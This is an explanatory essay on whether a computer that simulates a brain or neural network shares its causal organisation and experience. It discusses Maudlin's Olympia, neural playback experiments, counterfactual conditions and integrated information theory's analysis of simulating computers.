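Strong encryption mixes the values far more thoroughly. If the computer holds the key, it decrypts each value before using it and encrypts the result before storing it. The unencrypted values appear briefly in the processor's registers, where they determine what happens next. So the machine does the decoding itself, and an observer only has to describe it.

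The hardest case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The key can be kept far from the computer, which never stores a plain 1 for "A is on", and the same value can be encrypted in many different ways.

Even so, the key doesn't seem to create the match. Suppose the key is 256 bits long and the network has 100 neurons, each on or off. If decrypting with a wrong key gives random results, a wrong key has a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting any one transition right, and a 1 in 2^300 chance of getting three in a row. There are 2^256 possible keys, so the chance that any wrong key matches even three transitions is at most about 1 in 18 trillion. By contrast, someone who labels each state separately, as Putnam did, can match any run, but needs 100,000 bits of labels for 1,000 steps. The right key works for runs of any length, still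 works if someone replaces one encrypted value with another, and would also decrypt any other data encrypted with it, such as a payroll.

This suggests that the encrypted simulation has the network's causal pattern, although nobody without the key could recognize it. An opponent can appeal to Egan's suggestion that a physical distinction matters only if something uses it. No circuit in the computer responds one way to all the encrypted forms of "on" and another way to all the forms of "off", because that requires the key. Kanai and Ma's condition about causal role doesn't clearly settle the dispute, because the encrypted forms of "on" have a common role in the whole calculation, but no single part of the machine reacts to what they have in common.

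An ordinary brain simulation is far from this borderline, because its mapping from neurons to memory is a list of addresses that the processor itself uses to fetch each neuron's value.

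## Does it matter what the system would have done?

When a computer runs the three-neuron program, its memory goes through the right series of states, but a recording can do that too. Suppose a programmer saves the contents of cells 10, 11 and 12 at every step, then writes a second program that copies the saved values back into those cells in order. Starting from (1,0,0), both programs alternate between (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). But if someone sets cell 12 to 1 at the start, the first program moves to (1,1,0) and then turns all three neurons on permanently, while the second still moves to (0,1,0), as it would have without the change.

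The playback does not meet Chalmers's definition of implementation, which requires every possible state to lead to the right next state, including states that never occur. Campero and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Colin Klein to show why a definition needs a condition like this. A videotape of Klein's life can go through the same sequence of states as his life, but it computes nothing and has no mind.

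The condition also creates a difficulty, because a headache seems to depend on what is happening in someone's brain now, and it is hard to see how events that never happen could contribute to it. Klein also points out that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is weak evidence against the condition, because a drug that stops neurons from firing changes both what they do and what they would do. A better test would keep a system's activity the same and change only what it would have done in other circumstances.

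### Maudlin's lazy machine

The philosopher Tim Maudlin designed a machine for this purpose. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. He builds it as follows:

1. Take any machine that runs the program, and call it Klara. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step, Klara reads a trough, may fill or empty it, and moves to another.
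2. Choose one starting memory and note which troughs Klara visits during the run. Rearrange the troughs in the order of these visits. If Klara returns to a trough, put a second one at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm doesn't respond to what the troughs contain, so it only replays the run.
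4. Add the missing counterfactuals. Put a float in each trough and chain it to a new copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds still in the state Klara had reached at that point. If a trough has the wrong contents when the arm arrives, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The arm then stops, and that copy of Klara takes over.

Maudlin calls the whole device Olympia. It responds correctly to every possible starting memory, so it runs the program. But with the chosen memory, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still. Only the arm and the latches that release the floats do anything.

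Suppose a thin piece of metal now hangs between the gear teeth of each copy without touching them. If a float ever released one of these copies, the gears would jam. Olympia therefore no longer runs the program, although everything that moves during the chosen run moves exactly as before. A computational theory of consciousness seems to imply that Olympia had a toothache before and has none now, because of pieces of metal that never touched the gears. Maudlin gets the same result by letting the chains rust until they would snap if a float pulled them.

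The contradiction comes from three assumptions:

- Any machine that runs a certain program on certain data has a certain experience while it does so.
- Nothing has that experience unless it performs a nontrivial computation.
- Two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during that period.

The first assumption implies that the working Olympia has a toothache. The second implies that the jammed one doesn't, because all that remains is an arm that would do the same thing whatever the data. The third implies that either both machines have a toothache or neither does. Maudlin keeps the third assumption and concludes that a computational theory of consciousness is impossible.

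Chalmers's principle says that organization is enough for experience, not that experience requires it, so it doesn't include the second assumption. But he would gain little by rejecting that assumption, because if the arm could have a toothache by itself, a recording would be enough for experience, just as a brain is.

His demand for separate regions doesn't exclude Olympia either. If Klara simulates a brain and keeps each neuron's state in its own troughs, Olympia uses those troughs too, and responds correctly if someone changes a trough. His suggestion that a uniform mechanism should underlie each transition might exclude Olympia, because sometimes the arm changes the troughs and sometimes a copy of Klara does.

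Someone might object that the third assumption doesn't apply to Olympia because a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in physical activity. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine in which a ball released in the same way always takes the same path. Removing pins far from that path changes where other balls would go without affecting this ball's motion.

Maudlin then applies the point to brains. Suppose a person's brain activity is the same, spike for spike, during two periods, but between them someone cuts a synapse that played no part in either. He finds it incredible that the person might have been conscious only the first time. A defender of counterfactuals can reply that one synapse is a tiny part of the brain's organization, so losing it would change experience only slightly. But someone could cut a great many unused synapses, which would change the organization a lot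 without changing the firing.

Maudlin also points out that arguments for silicon minds rely on similar intuitions. This is awkward for Chalmers, who objected to Searle's example of the trapped patient by arguing that a belief can't change unless the processing does. But if unused synapses are part of the organization that fixes beliefs, a belief could change while every neuron fired exactly as before.

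Maudlin objects to defining the causal pattern by counterfactuals alone, because slack chains can then take the place of signals. This doesn't show that minds need biology. He has no objection to a silicon brain, or even a hydraulic one, whose parts send one another real pulses in the same pattern as neurons. That pattern is close to what Chalmers means by causal topology.

### Playing a brain's activity back into it

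Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), imagine a similar experiment on a brain. A participant sees a green light and presses a button when she consciously perceives it, while equipment records every spike in every neuron. The researchers then do three things:

1. They play the recording back into the same neurons through voltage clamps, devices that inject whatever current will hold a neuron's voltage at a chosen value. Every neuron fires as before, and the participant presses the button again. But the clamps now cause the spikes, and the neurons no longer affect one another's firing.
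2. They use light to block every synapse. The firing stays the same because the clamps already control it.
3. They cut out the visual cortex and move it away from the rest of the brain, still playing back the recording. They could go on cutting until the neurons were scattered.

If experience depends only on firing, then scattered neurons could see green. If it instead ends at the first step, identical firing can occur with or without experience. Gidon and colleagues don't choose between these answers, but they argue that the experiment challenges the usual view that spikes cause consciousness. They also ask why the brain should differ from the heart, which would still pump blood if someone replayed the activity of its cells.

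Chalmers can say that the first step destroys the brain's causal topology, because the neurons stop interacting. Pumping blood is different because it depends on how the heart moves, whatever makes it move. But the first step removes both actual and counterfactual interactions, so it can't show which kind matters.

A later experiment separates them. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a network of two input nodes and five neurons, each of which received signals from three others. They recorded the neurons' voltages while the network responded to green light. Then they played the voltages back through simulated clamps that injected current only when a neuron's voltage departed from the recording.

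| Light | Clamps | Current from the clamps | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | None | All five |
| Green | On | None | All five |
| Red | Off | None | One |
| Red | On | Replaces the missing input | All five |

Under green light, the neurons make one another fire in the same way whether the clamps are on or off. But with the clamps on, the network can no longer respond differently to red, so Gidon and colleagues call the clamps a "counterfactual eraser". They assume for the sake of argument that the network's computation produces an experience of green, and invite readers to substitute a more plausible network. A functionalist then has to say that switching on the clamps changes or ends the experience, although the clamps do nothing to the neurons. Gidon and colleagues think this challenges the idea that consciousness arises from computation.

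One objection to this conclusion is that something can override a disposition without removing it. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as a glass's fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Similarly, the neurons may keep all their dispositions even though the clamps would override them. Gidon and colleagues treat the clamps as part of the computing system because the clamps make other states unreachable.

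But they also compare the clamps to a device in a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and this comparison supports the opposite view. The device would force a man called Jones to commit an immoral act if he changed his mind. He never does, so the device stays inactive, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. We naturally think of the device as separate from Jones, with no effect on the decision he actually made.

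This reply also applies to the metal between the gears in Olympia, but not to a cut synapse or a missing copy of Klara, where the disposition itself is gone.

### Can a computation do without idle parts?

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia never computes, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what happens. The contents of the troughs don't cause the arm's movements, so Olympia doesn't meet this condition with or without the metal, and the contradiction disappears. A full trough holds up its float, which keeps the chain from pulling, but this only prevents an interruption and doesn't produce the arm's next movement.

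Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, instead denies that a computation needs the parts it isn't using. On his account, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. A system can therefore implement a program running on some inputs without implementing it running on others. Removing parts that would be used only for other inputs doesn't change what the system is computing now, so an unused synapse wouldn't matter either.

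An account like this needs a lower limit, because a recording handles exactly one input. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) suggests one in its reply to Maudlin. A system might be conscious if it checks at every step whether the run has gone off course, but not if it merely replays the right activity. Olympia's floats might pass this test even when the copies of Klara can't run, in which case the test would treat the working and jammed versions alike.

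Kanai and Ma keep the full set of counterfactuals but require the parts that carry them to be active in producing the system's current state. In their example with two variables, the machine reads and writes the register for y at every step. The same register would change the rest of the run if someone altered it, so it meets the requirement. The copies of Klara don't, since they stand idle. (Kanai and Ma call the arm the idle part, but the arm does nearly all the work.)

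This rule excludes both a recording, which lacks the counterfactuals, and Olympia, which relies on idle parts for them. Maudlin ended his paper with a similar demand that the nature of a system's activity should directly support its counterfactuals. Kanai and Ma say that their rule follows from the conditions for an intrinsic partition. But Olympia's idle copies would respond lawfully to interventions, so the rule looks like an additional condition.

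### Unused rows and unused weights

An ordinary simulation also has idle parts. Consider three ways to program the three-neuron network, all of which give the right next state for all eight possible states:

| How the program finds the next state | What is idle while the network alternates |
|---|---|
| It loads every input and applies the rules | Nothing |
| It skips any input that can't change the result | Two of the five loads, at every second step |
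| It looks up the current state in a table with eight rows | Six of the eight rows |

The second program saves time by not loading C when B is on, because A will then come on whatever C is doing. The third program's run uses only the rows for (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), so deleting the other six would not change the run. If Kanai and Ma's rule applies to every row, the third program doesn't realize the network during this run, although the first does. It would be surprising if this choice of programming method determined whether a simulated brain was conscious.

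Large simulations leave most of their stored weights unused for long periods. In Schöfmann and colleagues' patch of cortex, the 25 or so neurons that fire in a typical 0.1-millisecond step send signals through only about 97,000 of the 300 million synapses. A program like NEST would read about one weight in 3,000 during that step. Over a tenth of a second, the patch's 77,000 neurons would produce about 25,000 spikes, so at least two-thirds of the neurons would not fire and their outgoing weights would not be read.

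But a brain that fired in the same way would leave the same synapses unused. If the rule removes every idle part from the organization, it also removes much of the brain's organization, and so gives no reason to prefer the brain to the simulation.

Kanai and Ma could relax the rule to include parts that act at some point in the system's normal operation. Most synapses would probably pass, given enough time. But then someone could bring Olympia's copies of Klara back into its organization by running each one occasionally.

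A better question may be how much of the response would depend on idle parts. If a silent neuron in the simulation had fired, the processor would have delivered its spike with the same instructions and circuits it already used for other spikes. Only the neuron's stored connections are idle. In Olympia, an entire stationary machine would have to start up. The shared processor is therefore an advantage here, although it counted against the computer on Shiller's condition that parts produce their own changes. In a brain, each synapse has its own signalling machinery, all of which may be idle when the synapse is unused.

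### Actual activity or dispositions?

The best evidence that the simulation shares the network's pattern was that changing a stored value between steps has the same results as changing the corresponding neuron. But nobody changes anything in a normal run. If only actual causal activity counts, we have to look at what the machine did. It fetched instructions, passed numbers through shared registers and stored the results one at a time. A's stored 1 did lead to B's stored 1, so part of the network's pattern is still there. But it exists only through those loads and stores, and the three programs produce it by different sequences of events. The pattern among the registers then becomes decisive, which makes Shiller's complaint that stored numbers do nothing themselves much more serious.

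However, it is hard to describe even a brain's activity without mentioning what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that neuron B stays off because neuron A was off. No pulse passes between them, and the obvious reason to say that A made a difference is that B would have come on if A had fired. Gidon and colleagues rely on a mechanistic view of causation instead of a counterfactual one. If only transmitted pulses count as causes on that view, a silent neuron contributes nothing. Yet Campero and colleagues note that an artificial neuron carries information even when it doesn't fire, as does a zero in a machine-learning model's lists of numbers. One could argue the same for a silent neuron in a brain. In the first of the three programs, a zero also has a physical effect, since the processor loads it into a register like any other value.

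If dispositions count, all three programs share the network's organization, and unread weights belong to the simulation just as unused synapses belong to the brain. The match between steps then matters much more, and Chalmers's second premise is easier to defend. But he would have to accept that a synapse can affect what someone feels during a minute in which it does nothing, and explain why Olympia's slack chains can't affect experience in the same way.

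## What does integrated information theory say about a computer simulating a network?

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that experience depends on dispositions, so a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could fire, and stops contributing if something makes it unable to. Its proponents therefore accept that cutting unused synapses can change an experience while every neuron fires as before, a result Maudlin found incredible.

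Proponents of integrated information theory have also calculated how a simple computer's causal structure differs from that of a network it simulates, and they conclude that the computer doesn't have the network's experience. They don't think being made of silicon rules out consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural one's. Their main disagreement is therefore with Chalmers's second premise.

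### Units, cuts and the exclusion rule

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, start from the view that every experience exists for its own subject and is specific, unified, definite and structured. For each of these five properties, they state a matching requirement on physical systems.

Integrated information theory describes a system as a set of units, each on or off, with a table giving the probability of each next state from each current state. In principle, one could fill in the table by setting the units to each state and observing what follows. A system has cause–effect power over itself to the extent that its current state constrains its previous and next states.

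To find out whether it does this as a single whole, one cuts the units into parts, treats the influences across the cut as random, and calculates how much constraint is lost. The system's integrated information, φₛ, is the loss from the cut that removes the least constraint. A cut can apply to influences in just one direction, so φₛ is zero if one part affects the other but isn't affected by it.

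For example, here are two devices that count to four with two bits:

| Step | First device | Second device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 1 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| 2 | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| 3 | (1,1) | (1,0) |

Both then return to (0,0). In the first device, the right bit flips at every step, whatever the left bit is. The left bit has no influence on the right one, so a cut from left to right changes nothing and φₛ is zero. In the second device, the left bit copies the right one, and the right bit becomes the opposite of the left one. A cut in either direction changes what happens, so the pair is irreducible.

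A brain may contain many overlapping sets of units with φₛ above zero. Under the exclusion rule, only the set with the highest φₛ, called a complex, supports an experience, and any set that overlaps it supports none. The rule also applies to grain, which is the size of the units (neurons, parts of neurons or groups of neurons) and the length of the interval over which they change. Only the grain with the highest φₛ counts.

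A second quantity, Φ, measures how much causal structure a complex has. It is the sum of the irreducible causes and effects of the complex's subsets of units, along with the overlaps among them. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026), φₛ determines which candidate is the complex, and Φ describes that complex. IIT's proponents identify the causal structure with the experience, and Φ with the quantity of consciousness. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example in which two systems perform the same function and have the same φₛ, but one has a lower Φ because fewer of its subsets contribute.

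### PQRS and its simulator

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this method to a small network and a computer that simulates it exactly. The network has four units, P, Q, R and S, and 16 possible states. A complete list of its rules therefore contains 64 next values, four for each state.

The computer has 117 units, also simple on–off elements, arranged like those of an ordinary stored-program machine. It works as follows:

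1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the network's current state.
2. Other registers hold a program that encodes the network's rules.
3. A multiplexer, which is a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the current state with the program to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the result until a clock allows the data registers to change.

The cycle takes eight updates, and the data registers hold the old state until it ends. When read once per cycle, the registers go through the same states as PQRS indefinitely.

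The researchers then looked for complexes in both systems. PQRS has only 15 subsets to check. The computer has about 1.7 × 10^35, but Marshall and colleagues explain that its bottlenecks, where causal influence has to pass through a few central components, make shortcuts possible. They report these results:

| | PQRS | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| φₛ of the whole system | Above 0 | 0 |
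| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 in each complex |

As expected, the whole computer has a φₛ of zero. If a clock drives the registers and nothing drives the clock, a one-way cut from the registers to the clock removes no causal influence. The same is true of a program that the rest of the machine reads but never rewrites. More importantly, the computer has no large complex even without such parts. It breaks into 24 small pieces, none of which resembles PQRS, and Marshall and colleagues say this holds across the system's states.

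### Other targets, larger computers and coarser units

The researchers also had the computer simulate a different target, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110, a rule for updating a row of cells from the states of their neighbours. WXYZ has a very different causal structure from PQRS, but the computer's complexes remained simple and much the same. This is expected, because reprogramming the computer changes the contents of some registers but not its wiring.

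Marshall and colleagues argue that the computer could be made large enough to simulate any system without removing the features that break it up. Findlay and colleagues are slightly more cautious about brains, concluding that a computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without replicating our experience. Tononi and Koch (2015) took the same view earlier, in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, of a simulation detailed enough to include the biophysics of neurons and synapses.

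Nobody has done the calculation for a real computer. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains that the numbers of states, subsets and cuts grow exponentially, so exact results are feasible only for very small networks, typically of three to six units. A real computer with an independent clock would still have a φₛ of zero as a whole. But a large part of it might have a higher φₛ, because processors contain feedback loops and the cores of a supercomputer send signals to one another in both directions.

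Marshall and colleagues say that the computer still lacks the target's structure when one groups its units more coarsely, treating logic gates, registers or whole processing units as single black boxes. They attribute this to the bottlenecks and to a mismatch between the groupings that IIT permits and the ones that matter to the simulation. A coarse unit must have irreducible cause–effect power of its own because otherwise, they argue, one would be building a system with this power from components that lack it. Their negative result therefore applies to coarse units that meet this condition, and gives little information about other ways to group the machine's parts.

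They don't think all machines must fail. They plan to analyse neuromorphic computers, which lack the central bottlenecks, and mention BrainScaleS as a possible platform. But they acknowledge that such a machine might have a rich causal structure unrelated to the network it was simulating. Giving each neuron its own circuit would remove the objection about a shared processor, but might not meet IIT's requirements. They also now regard some indeterminism as essential to a system's intrinsic cause–effect power, so they want to add randomness to both the target and the computer.

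### From circuits to experience

One can accept the difference between the two circuits without accepting IIT. The wiring shows that the 117 units don't affect one another in the way that P, Q, R and S do. The same was true of the registers in the three-neuron program. IIT adds a way to measure the difference, and the study shows that changing the program doesn't remove it.

The conclusion about experience also depends on identifying an experience with a cause–effect structure, on the exclusion rule, and on the restriction on coarse units. Without these assumptions, the machine could have both its hardware's causal pattern and the network's, as a constructive abstraction allows.

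Marshall and colleagues argue that evidence from human brains supports IIT. The theory explains why the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness despite having more neurons than the cortex, because the cerebellum's circuits are modular and mostly run in one direction. IIT also led to a clinical measure based on the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. The measure reliably separates conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anaesthesia and patients with brain injuries.

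The clinical results with magnetic pulses are good evidence that widespread, varied interaction accompanies consciousness in human brains. Albantakis notes that other researchers call this idea "weak" IIT, to distinguish it from the "strong" version, which identifies experiences with particular causal structures. IIT's conclusion about the computer depends on the strong version. The clinical results also don't support the exclusion rule, because a brain would respond to a pulse in the same way whether only one system in it had experiences or several overlapping systems did.

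Tononi and Koch also compare a simulated brain to a computer simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the machine. They think the simulated brain similarly lacks the real causal power that consciousness requires. But mass is a poor comparison because it isn't an organizational invariant. Cause–effect structure depends only on how a system's units affect one another, so by IIT's own account it would survive a change of material. The comparison doesn't settle whether it would also survive simulation, which depends on whether the simulated neurons count as units.

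Exclusion also conflicts with Chalmers's first premise. Suppose a chip replaces a neuron and does exactly what the neuron did, but the chip's internal circuits have a higher φₛ than the whole brain. The chip would then be a complex, and the whole brain could no longer be one. The organization of the remaining neurons and the chip would be the same as before, but the person's experience would have changed or disappeared. Under IIT, having the right organization is not enough, because an overlapping system may be more integrated.

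### Shanahan's replacement argument

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, calls IIT a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism because, under IIT, a conventional computer would not be conscious even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. He challenges this with versions of the gradual replacement argument.

A brain made of separate chips need not be a problem for IIT, since it might keep the neurons' causal structure. IIT faces a difficulty when an ordinary computer gradually takes over the neurons' work while exchanging signals with those that remain. The person goes on talking about bright colours and loud noises as before. But by the end, according to IIT, no one is seeing or hearing them, because the machine consists only of small complexes.

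Chalmers's argument assumes that experience wouldn't vanish at a single step, but IIT's rule of selecting the system with the highest φₛ can produce such a jump. Suppose the whole system has a φₛ of 7.1 and the remaining neurons by themselves have 7.0. If the next replacement lowers the whole system's φₛ to 6.9 and hardly changes that of the remaining neurons, the complex suddenly shrinks to those neurons. A defender of IIT can therefore reject Chalmers's claim about sudden changes by appealing to a general rule that isn't specific to replacement.

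This doesn't remove the oddity that Shanahan's argument relies on. If the computer has taken over most of a person's visual processing, the person may still describe the whole scene in detail, even though the complex includes very little of the machinery that produces the description. Proponents have to say that the description no longer expresses what any single subject judges. That position is consistent, but it implies that a person's ordinary, well-functioning judgements can become unreliable because of how engineers arranged some circuits. Anyone persuaded by the fading or dancing qualia argument will count this heavily against IIT.

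### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues published a more general objection, the unfolding argument. A feed-forward network is one in which signals travel in one direction and never return, so its φₛ is zero. The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing them with what people report or do.
2. For any network with feedback, one can build a feed-forward network with the same outputs for the same inputs, by giving each time step its own units, as in the unrolled circuit.
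3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports, although IIT implies that one may be conscious and the other can't be.
4. No experiment that relies on reports could show that this difference is real. A theory that ties consciousness to causal structure is therefore either false or beyond the reach of science.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 statement of the theory, accepts the second and third steps. It concludes that an unconscious system could in principle perform any behaviour of a conscious one.

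Unfolding is impractical for a brain. One second of a network with 86 billion neurons, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, would take 10,000 copies of the network, or about 860 trillion artificial neurons. But feed-forward counterparts don't always have to be so large. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) uses a method from automata theory to construct counterparts that match the original's overall states as well as its behaviour. The two counters are a small example. Both use two bits and cycle through four states, but only the second has bits that affect each other.

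Proponents of IIT object to the first step. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun replied in 2019 that a science of consciousness should go beyond functionalism and behaviourism, and Negro defended IIT's method of starting from experience in 2020. Albantakis similarly says that we can validate a theory only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it, and then extend the theory to harder cases.

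Scientists often extend well-tested theories to things they can't observe, so this is a reasonable reply to the charge that IIT is unscientific. It helps less in choosing between theories that make the same predictions about brains. Under one theory, consciousness might depend only on the hardware's finest irreducible pattern, while under another, the pattern among neurons might be enough wherever it occurs. Human experiments could support both equally.

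IIT makes the unusual prediction that disabling a person's silent neurons will change their experience. Albantakis says that researchers are evaluating this prediction. An experiment can detect the change only if it eventually affects what the person reports. If activity stayed the same throughout the brain, including the parts that control speech, the person would say the same things whether IIT was true or false. The unfolded network poses the same problem.

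The unfolding argument is awkward for Chalmers too. His combinatorial-state automata distinguish the two counters, because their parts depend on each other differently, so he can't say that identical behaviour is all that matters. Kanai and Ma changed their position for a similar reason. They had defined a system's states by the outputs that would follow every possible series of inputs, which made a network and its unfolded version equivalent, but they now consider that definition incomplete because it leaves out the internal mechanisms.

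### If a coarser description also counted

Kanai and Ma challenge IIT's use of hardware elements as the units by letting a unit combine several physical elements. They also question IIT's exclusion postulate.

The multiplexer finds the next state from the values of P′, Q′, R′ and S′ at the start of each eight-update cycle, so changing Q′ at that moment should have the same result, one cycle later, as changing Q in the target. As long as the program stays the same, the table for these four variables, taken at the start of each cycle, is identical to the table for PQRS. IIT calculates φₛ and Φ from the table and the current state. If these variables counted as units, they would therefore have the same φₛ, Φ and causal structure as the target.

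The verdict therefore depends on which descriptions one allows:

| Rule | What the computer contains |
|---|---|
| Coarse units must be irreducible, and only the highest φₛ counts | 24 small complexes |
| The four variables also qualify as units, and only the highest φₛ counts | A copy of PQRS's complex, if its φₛ is higher than that of anything it overlaps |
| The four variables qualify, and each grain can have its own complexes | The small complexes and a copy of PQRS's complex |

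The second row shows that exclusion alone doesn't rule out the simulation and might even favour it. The main reason the theory rules it out is the restriction on coarse units, and the case for that restriction is similar to Shiller's case for causal integration. Each data register relies on machinery that also serves the other three, so it isn't a self-contained unit, whereas P, Q, R and S each respond to their inputs on their own. If someone built PQRS out of transistors, each unit would also be a coarse grouping, but it would have its own circuit.

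Abandoning exclusion completely might give a brain with 86 billion neurons 86 billion almost identical minds, besides countless smaller ones, because removing any one neuron leaves the rest highly integrated. Exclusion avoids this. The milder rule in the last row of the table would avoid most of it too, because it still allows only one mind among overlapping sets at the same grain. But it could give an ordinary brain several minds, for instance one at the level of neurons and another at the level of larger groups of cells. Chalmers has already accepted that one piece of matter might support more than one mind, so this shouldn't trouble him much.

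IIT's proponents derive exclusion from the premise that every experience is definite, containing what it does and nothing more. The premise seems true, but exclusion doesn't follow from it. A person's visual field can have definite contents even if some of the neurons that contribute to it also contribute to another subject's definite experience. Neither subject would notice the other, and each would find its own experience complete.
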